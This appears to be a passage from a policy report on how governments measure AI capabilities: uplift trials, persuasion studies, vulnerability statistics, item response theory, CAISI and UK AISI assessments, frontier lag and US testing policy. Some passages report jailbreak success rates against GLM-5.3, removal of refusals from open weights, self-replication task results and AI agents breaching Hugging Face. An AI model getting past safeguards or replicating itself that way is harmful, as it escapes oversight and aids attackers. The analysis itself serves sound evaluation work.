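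Amazon had defined "material uplift" beforehand as a statistically significant improvement in a score of at least a tenth of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met the standard. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

This rule is better at avoiding false alarms than at detecting real effects. The researchers compared many scores, some of which would differ by chance, so they required stronger evidence for each one. With about 45 people in most groups, a moderate improvement could easily fail to qualify. A model could also fail to qualify if it greatly helped beginners but added nothing to a finished plan, even though a government might worry most about beginners. The absence of material uplift in the biological plans is therefore only limited reassurance.

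Developers also run much smaller trials before a release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one run by Reflection, which makes Beam. Reflection gave ten novices Beam and ten others Kimi K3, asked them to plan how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon, and checked the plans for 14 necessary elements. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with groups this small. In a pass-or-fail test, if nobody in one group of ten passed, at least five people in the other would have to pass for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

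Reflection chose Kimi K3 for comparison because it wanted to know how much risk releasing Beam would add. That comparison suits a company deciding on one release, but a government that collected only such comparisons could miss a steady rise in risk. If each of ten successive releases raised novices' success rate by a tenth, trials of this size would probably detect none of the increases, although together they would multiply the rate by 2.6. Governments should therefore include a comparison group with no AI in some trials, even though few people now work without it.

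### Persuasion

In persuasion experiments, the participants are the model's targets, and researchers measure whether it changes their minds. People can take part online in a few minutes, so these experiments can be hundreds of times larger than a laboratory trial. UK AISI's main experiments, which *Science* published, involved nearly 77,000 people and 19 models that argued about 707 political issues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and that changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Making models larger or tailoring arguments to each person mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

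A campaign group could take a smaller model and train it to persuade, so a government that tested only the largest models, as their developers supplied them, could underestimate this risk.

People may also change their answer to a survey question without changing their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real UK petitions. The researchers counted a signature only if the person completed every step of the process, and the conversations still had sizeable effects on political behaviour.

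Signing a petition takes little effort, though, and these participants had already agreed to talk to a model. During an election, most people would probably close the chat. The experiments measure how persuasive a model is once it has someone's attention. A government would need separate evidence on how easily a campaign could get that attention.

### Results that arrive after the next model

Trials take months to run and analyse, and developers release new models in the meantime. During the last three weeks of Hong's trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. The organisers gave participants access to both, but too late for most of the work. They published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and warned against using them as a worst-case estimate. An earlier trial by the research organisation RAND, which Gupta and colleagues summarise,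 used models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without them.

A finding that models provide little help goes out of date faster than a finding that they help a great deal. If one model makes novices much more successful, later models will probably help at least as much, unless their safeguards prevent it. But a finding of little help may stop being true when a new model removes an obstacle that limited people in the earlier trial. In Hong's trial, one obstacle was the models' mistakes with DNA sequences. An evaluator can test each new model for those mistakes in a few days, and repeat the full trial once they become rare.

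Governments could also shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory, ethical approval and a list of willing participants ready between trials. They would still have to choose between speed and precision. A trial with 20 people can finish before a model's release, but it can detect only very large effects. Detecting moderate effects takes several hundred people, and by the time a trial of that size ends, few people may still use the model it tested.

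### Incidents and software flaws

A single incident can prove that something is possible. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, cited a Bloomberg report that the breach took hours and that a human would probably have needed weeks. The breach is more direct evidence that models can break into a real company than any simulated network could have provided. But one incident does not give a success rate, because outsiders do not know how many similar attempts failed or went unnoticed.

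Developers' reports of misuse cover more cases, but each company can report only what it detects on its own service, so the reports leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. If the number of reported cases doubles, misuse may have doubled or the company may have hired more investigators, and an outsider usually cannot tell which.

Statistics on software flaws are much better. Organisations around the world give each published flaw a number, and security companies and agencies list the ones that attackers have used. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The figures come from the security company VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*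 (Garrity, 2026) puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at 1.4% for the first half of the year, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

A falling share is only partly reassuring, because the number of exploited flaws can still rise if the number published rises faster. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2025, and Garrity counts another 495 in the first half of 2026. Other organisations' counts also show exploitation rising, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) and *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026).

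| Who counted, and when | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against the previous six months | up 45% | up 10% |
| Cisco Talos, October 2026 against a year earlier | up 105% | up 37% |
| Google, January to August 2026 | monthly number doubled | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |

The rows use different lists and periods, so the growth rates are not directly comparable. Exploitation is growing in all three counts, though VulnCheck and Talos both show it growing more slowly than publication.

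The ratio of exploited to published flaws has other problems. The exploited flaws include old ones that attackers have only recently begun to use, while the published flaws are all newly recorded. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not calculate this ratio, partly because more organisations can now issue flaw numbers, which raises only the published count. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* adds that GitHub and VulnCheck have been filling in old records. Even the yearly total is uncertain. Zero Day Clock listed 57,883 flaws for the first eight months of 2026, so reaching 100,000 by mid-November would take about 17,000 a month. Google counted 10,740 in August, which was a record. Either the pace jumped in the autumn or the counts cover different records.

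The data also arrive late. In the first half of 2026, the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on VulnCheck's exploited list was 80 days.

The hardest problem is that these numbers depend on much more than what models can do. Of 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. Garrity concludes that the evidence so far does not support the hype about AI-assisted discovery. But defenders reported many of these flaws so that they could be fixed, and Anthropic had restricted its strongest model to selected organisations for much of that period. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI study new patches and then attack anyone who has not installed them. The flaws used in such attacks would not count as AI discoveries, even though AI had made the attacks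 possible.

How quickly defenders patch flaws also matters. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws found with its models and reported 5,087 to the people who maintain the software, who had patched 629. Anthropic had lowered some totals after finding duplicates, according to its notes on the figures, *About this dashboard*. If attackers gained access to similar models before the maintainers caught up, exploitation could rise sharply without any new advance in AI.

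The health ministry would have the same difficulty with its own figures. Successful attacks on hospitals might fall because the police had arrested one gang, the new backups had made extortion less profitable, or the gangs had moved on to schools. None of these would mean models had become worse at attacking hospitals, so a fall in attacks would be a poor reason to stop testing the models.

### Expert forecasts

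Experts can estimate things that tests and incident data don't cover, such as how many groups would attempt a biological attack if it became easier. Surveying them takes weeks and costs little compared with a trial. Forecasters can also predict a trial's result before it begins, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious.

Forecasters have a mixed record on measurable questions. Before Hong's trial, experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. The internet group's actual rate was about half the prediction, and the model group's was about a fifth. FIRST, an association of security teams, forecast too few software flaws for 2026. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that FIRST's mid-year forecast was roughly 66,000, and by November VulnCheck's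 count was well above that. Computer Weekly reports that the 2025 total was 49,972, just below the top of FIRST's predicted range, 50,000.

Some trials also rely on expert judgement to measure their results. In Amazon's study, experts estimated each plan's chance of success, because nobody could try the plans out. If experts overestimate novices' written plans as much as they overestimated novices' laboratory work, those estimates are too high. The comparison between groups is more reliable, because an error that affects both groups equally largely cancels out.

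### Where the evidence on Claude Mythos agreed and clashed

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was much better than earlier ones both at finding software flaws and at exploiting them. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence for each claim separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

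Benchmarks and analyses of real software both showed a jump in exploitation ability with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). In Anthropic's analyses of real software, Mythos Preview often ran its own code on a target, which earlier models had rarely done. Some of the comparisons used to argue that it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 relied on an early version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models were close to the maximum score.

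The evidence on finding flaws conflicted. No public benchmark was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at what had happened in practice. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws found was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Better models may not explain all of this increase, because Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for organisations to search their software, and an older model with that budget might have found many of the same flaws.

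Other evidence suggested a smaller gain. The security company AISLE said that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. Curl may also have had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have found little.

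Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that its main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Those advantages could still matter a great deal, because people have to check the reports. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users in May also depended on skilled staff.

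An evaluator could resolve much of the disagreement by giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget to search the same programs. The programs would need serious flaws the evaluator knew about but had not published, so neither model could have read about them. The evaluator should also count the hours engineers spend checking each model's reports, because a model that finds no more flaws than the other but halves that time would still let a small security team fix more of them.

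## Comparing models across time and between countries

The health ministry's best model went from one success in twenty to seven on the same imitation network, so the ministry could be fairly confident that models had improved. Suppose its engineers then build a harder network, and next year's model succeeds five times. The ministry could not tell from the scores alone whether models had got better or worse. To keep a record over several years, evaluators need a scale that does not depend on the tasks used at the time.

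### Putting different tests on one scale

The usual solution is item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test item together. The chance that a model passes an item is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty in the same units, and exp is the exponential function. The last symbol, a, is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises as ability overtakes difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit a large table of which models passed which items. Only differences between abilities and difficulties matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

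With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time.

| Ability minus difficulty (θ − b) | Chance of passing | Information, P(1 − P) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 |

The last column shows how much information one item gives about the model's ability. An item that the model almost always passes or almost always fails adds very little. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so a hundred well-matched items give an error of 0.2 units, while a hundred items that are four units too easy give about 0.75. An evaluator would need about 1,400 of those easy items to match the precision of the hundred well-matched ones.

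Evaluators can put an old and a new test on one scale by giving a model some of the old items along with the new test. Suppose every item in the old test has difficulty 0, and last year's model passed half of them, so its ability is also 0. This year's model takes some of the old items and a new, harder test. It passes 88% of the old items, so its ability is 2, and half of the new ones, so their difficulty is also 2. Next year's model takes only the new test and passes 88%, so its ability is 4. It took none of the items that last year's model took, but the evaluator can still say that it is four units better and would pass about 98% of the old test.

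Mistakes in the shared items carry forward to later ratings. If some of these items had leaked into the training data of this year's model, so it passed 95% of them instead of 88%, the evaluator would estimate its ability at about 2.9. The new items would then look harder than they are, and every later model would be rated almost one unit too high. Shared items also stop working as links once all the new models pass them, because the results then give little information about the models' abilities.

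### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of the method. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. It ran nine current benchmarks in four domains. The table compares GLM-5.2's percentage scores with those of an earlier Chinese model and two American models.

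| Domain | Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | ExploitBench (attacks on known flaws) | 21.4 | not run | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (capture the flag) | 39.3 | 32 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
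| Science | FrontierScience (olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

CAISI combined these results with those from six older benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam and the cyber test Cybench, and fitted the formula to 15 benchmarks and 35 models. Including the old tests puts models from different years on the same scale. CAISI set a = 1 for every item because this version of the formula was simple and predicted results well. The drawback is that a badly worded question counts as much as a good one. The formula also allows the chance of success to fall to zero, although a weak model that guesses on a four-option question will be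 right a quarter of the time.

CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task, which makes one unit of θ about 174 points. It drew separate trend lines for the United States and China through each model that had beaten every earlier model from its own country, starting with OpenAI's o1. A separate calculation covered only the cyber tests.

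On this scale, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as capable in cyber as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The release dates imply a lag of about six months overall and four months in cyber.

The mathematics tests contributed little to this result, and the cyber tests and PortBench did far more to separate GLM-5.2 from the American models. All four models in the table passed at least 95% of the mathematics problems, and an item that a model passes 97% of the time provides only about a ninth as much information as one matched to its ability. Mythos Preview scored below GLM-5.2 on SMT 2025, but by less than two of the test's 58 problems. CAISI also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. Without it, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower, a larger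 effect than most of the differences between models.

To make the comparison fair, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for errors in the set-up, and tested the American models with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. However, the token budgets were small, at no more than a million weighted tokens for most of the agent tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain more from large budgets, so the comparison probably understates the American lead.

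Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built.

The assessment also covered safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks without describing them as malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. These results matter less than they would for a closed model, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals.

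### Other Chinese models

CAISI has assessed Chinese models since 2025, when it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones. That November, it rated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was the first of its assessments that year to quantify the lag, which CAISI estimated at about eight months. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28 points. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

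DeepSeek V4's eight-month lag and GLM-5.2's six-month lag are not strictly comparable. The DeepSeek evaluation included a fifth domain, abstract reasoning, in which DeepSeek V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI left that domain out of the GLM-5.2 calculation, so some of the apparent catching up may come from the change of tests.

In the joint British and American assessment in July, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, according to NIST. The strongest models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, but Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating has a wide margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone. All 41 tasks involve flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and a model could be unusually good or bad at exploiting V8 compared with other targets, such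 as hospital networks.

GLM-5.2's 24% is also higher than the 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment earlier that month. The difference is probably due to the set-up and is almost a third of Kimi K3's lead.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model. They argue that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could in April. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

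Other evaluators also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute measured GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. The size of that improvement depends on the starting point, since going from 10% to 20% is a gain of 0.8 units of ability and going from 40% to 80% is a gain of 1.8. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying patches that had not yet reached users.

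### Why estimates of the lag differ

The frontier lag, the time by which one group of models trails the best ones, shows a government how long defenders have to prepare. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. AISI's internal tests had put the gap at six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

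On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best at cyber work even when it was released. UK AISI's headline range is therefore accurate for GLM-5.2 but understates how far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro is.

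Private researchers have also estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index of ability, up from three months in an earlier estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's separate cyber index and GLM-5.3. The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

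| Estimate by | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models of 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
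| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, DeepSeek V4 looked about two months behind, because it matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On CAISI's benchmarks, which included private tests, it looked eight months behind. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. But the figure still depends on how CAISI weighted the five domains. It weighted them equally, and a government that cared mostly about cyberattacks would have chosen differently.

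Open-weight models also seem to do worse on long tasks. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, UK AISI calculated that they lag by four months on a popular collection of benchmarks and by up to eight months on long software tasks. It suggests that developers outside the lead may train harder for the popular benchmarks, or that open models may struggle more with long tasks. If developers are training for the benchmarks, the four-month figure understates the lag. If open models are weaker at long tasks, both figures are right, and a ministry should use the longer one for attacks that take many steps.

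Evaluators also disagree about what counts as catching up. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, just past Claude Opus 4.6's 16, which would put it five months behind. But Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, had done so only three months earlier. Three months is the safer figure for the health ministry because a gang can retry.

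Estimates of the lag also depend on the date they count back from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote in October that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". That model, GLM-5.3, was then two months old. If they were counting back from October, the lag at its release was four or five months, close to UK AISI's figure for GLM-5.2.

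The estimates also compare different groups of models. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while UK AISI compares open models with closed ones. Amazon's Ergo, for example, is both American and open. None of these comparisons includes models that companies have built but not released, so the gap to the best models in existence is larger than any of the estimates.

It is therefore hard to say whether the gap is narrowing. UK AISI's cyber figures suggest it is, but Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag rose from three months to four. The gap in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant, if progress speeds up. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 71% as long as the leader's. If it doubles every four months, that figure falls to 50%.

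### The British series and its doubling times

UK AISI published its Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, the first public series of this kind from a national government. The report drew on two years of tests on more than 30 models. In late 2023, the best models almost never completed software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models completed them more than 40% of the time. The success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% to 50% over roughly the same period. On 11 tasks related to self-replication, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025.

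UK AISI repeated most tasks ten times per model and plotted the best result achieved so far. It did not name the models, which makes the series hard for outsiders to check. For some models released before 2025, it tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date. This makes early models look better than they were, so the real improvement may have been faster than the charts show.

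The figure that attracted most attention was the roughly eight months it took for the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate to double. That length had risen from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. UK AISI described eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time.

A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by the time experts need, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a chosen rate, usually 50% or 80%. The non-profit METR developed the method. Evaluators time experts on each task, or ask them to estimate the time, and then run the model on all the tasks. They fit a curve to the model's success rate, using the item response formula with the logarithm of the task's length in place of its difficulty, and find the length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate. If halving a task's length doubles a model's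 odds of success, the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, because a success rate of 50% means odds of one to one and 80% means odds of four to one.

UK AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself might need much more or much less time. The estimate applies only to tasks like the ones in the test and to a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

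In February 2026 the institute revised its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means task lengths grow almost sixfold a year instead of less than threefold. Some of the change may be because the new estimate starts in late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared, and leaves out the slower progress earlier. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, and UK AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

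Leaving out any one model moves the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate does not depend on a single result. The task lengths are a bigger concern, because experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks and the remaining lengths are estimates. If experts overestimated all the lengths by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, because each horizon would be too long in the same proportion. But if they overestimated the long tasks more than the short ones, progress would look faster than it was.

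The suite also contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. At the 95% confidence level, six out of six is compatible with a success rate as low as 54% on tasks of that length in general, so it does not prove that the model's 80% horizon is above eight hours. The horizon could also be several days, but the suite's tasks are too short to measure that.

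### One general ability, or many?

If a model that is good at mathematics is also good at chemistry and cyberattack, a government could save money by tracking one number. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one such number. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026.

There is good evidence that general ability explains much of how models perform on different tests. CAISI's formula uses a single ability value for each model, but CAISI found that it predicted results well across very different tests. CAISI also used it to estimate DeepSeek V4's capture-the-flag score from a subset of the tasks. The similar doubling times for cyber and software tasks also suggest a common cause.

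Scores on almost any two tests will be closely correlated if the data cover several years, because newer models do better at nearly everything. Similarly, children's shoe sizes predict their reading scores because both increase with age. A ministry choosing between tests needs to know whether models with similar overall ability differ in particular domains, as they often do.

In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but trailed it on capture the flag (32% to 46%) and PortBench (44% to 60%). A government that looked only at mathematics would have concluded that China had caught up. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, from the news site The Decoder, suggests that distillation (training a model on another model's answers) may explain Kimi K3's weakness in cyber. This hypothesis would explain how a model could do well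 on common tests and badly on unusual ones.

Results can differ even between tests in the same domain. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, a gap far too large to be due to chance. On capture the flag, the other cyber test, Mythos Preview scored 66%, slightly below GPT-5.5. If one ability explained both tests, and the tasks within each were equally hard, Mythos Preview should have scored about 82% on capture the flag. In the self-replication tests, the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves to other machines and keep running there.

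The strength of a model's safeguards is even less closely related to its general ability. When UK AISI compared models' GPQA scores with how well the models resisted attacks, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

A government also cannot apply a standard correction to the general figure, because the sources differ on which direction the correction should go. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, whereas Epoch AI's two indices show open-weight models further behind in cyber than in general. The health ministry could have expected dangerous open models two months too late if it had relied on CAISI's overall figure, or two or three months too early if it had relied on Epoch AI's.

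A general index is still useful as a baseline for predicting how well a new model will do in each domain. An evaluator can then test the model on a fairly small number of items in each domain and investigate where the results differ from the prediction. For example, if a model did much better on pathogen questions than its general ability implied, its developer might have trained it on specialised data. This comparison requires separate biology tests, but with far fewer items than measuring the domain from scratch.

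## The United States: from open measurement to a classified threshold

The United States first divided capability testing among agencies by domain in October 2024, in a national security memorandum from President Biden. The AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, was to be AI developers' main contact in government and lead voluntary, unclassified tests. These would measure whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and how well they could act on their own. The Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, was to test for nuclear and radiological risks, and the NSA had to build fast, classified tests for cyberattack. The Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute were to work together to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats.

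Under this arrangement, secrets mostly stayed with the agencies that already held them. The Department of Energy's weapons scientists, for example, can legally read classified nuclear information that a model might work out during a test, while most outside testers cannot. Developers also had one main contact, so they didn't have to negotiate with every agency separately.

Some of the division of work survived the change of president. NIST still describes CAISI as industry's main contact for testing, and experts from other agencies comment on its evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce. The NSA now has a much larger role in cyber. But President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security has no equivalent of the nuclear, chemical and biological parts.

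### CAISI's mandate and agreements

CAISI's mandate dates from the summer of 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the centre and the White House published its AI Action Plan. CAISI was to test commercial models for risks to national security and to assess foreign ones. The plan instructed CAISI to study how far Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, quotes this instruction in a letter to Lutnick.

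OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first voluntary testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of participating developers to five in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but published only a handful. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency.

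Most of the assessments CAISI published were of Chinese open-weight models. Access is one reason, and politics may be another. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's consent. But a company that lends CAISI an unreleased model, sometimes with its safeguards removed, will probably share less if it expects the results to become public. American measurement was therefore never as open as later complaints about secrecy might suggest.

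The centre's legal position was also weak. On 31 March 2026, Mahmood (2026) warned in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that Congress had neither authorised CAISI in law nor funded it properly. Mahmood was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, so the criticism came from an ally. If a cabinet secretary can create an office without Congress, the administration can just as easily rename it, redirect it or tell it to be quiet, and over the next eight months it did all three. The bill to put CAISI into law, which Roll Call attributes to the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would make such changes harder.

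### What Claude Mythos exposed

Mahmood's paper argued that the government had too few technical staff to anticipate even predictable developments. Claude Mythos Preview tested that argument within weeks. Anthropic judged the model too useful to attackers for a general release. It shared a preview with 150 key organisations in cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

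That was a responsible decision, but a private company had made it. The government had no agreed way to choose which defenders should get a dangerous model first, and no list of hospitals, banks or utilities to prioritize. Access for one agency also did not mean access for another. Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI, but CISA was still waiting for the model weeks later.

The government also had not decided in advance what threshold of cyber ability would require action, or what the action would be. This helps explain the hurried meetings with bank chiefs.

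CAISI was poorly placed to help. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the move partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher. His former job gave him a conflict of interest to manage, but he also knew far more than most officials about the company whose model was causing the alarm. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST took over as acting head.

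### Section 3 of the June order, clause by clause

In May, Trump was due to sign an order on AI security that would have given the government 90 days of access to new models. He rejected it hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the period to 30 days. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers testing.

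Clause (a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials.

It is unclear whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold or deciding which models have crossed it. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, take it to mean that the agencies set the threshold and the director applies it. Others think the director does both. The difference matters because an official who does both can move the threshold to get the result they want for a particular model. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST, the country's measurement laboratory,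 has a say in designing the process, but the director does not have to consult it when the NSA uses that process.

The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn its score. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote on X that a company could decline to join the programme but could not refuse the label. The NSA could still test a model that anyone can buy. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but under section 5 it also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A company that thought the NSA had mislabelled its model would need some other legal ground to challenge the label.

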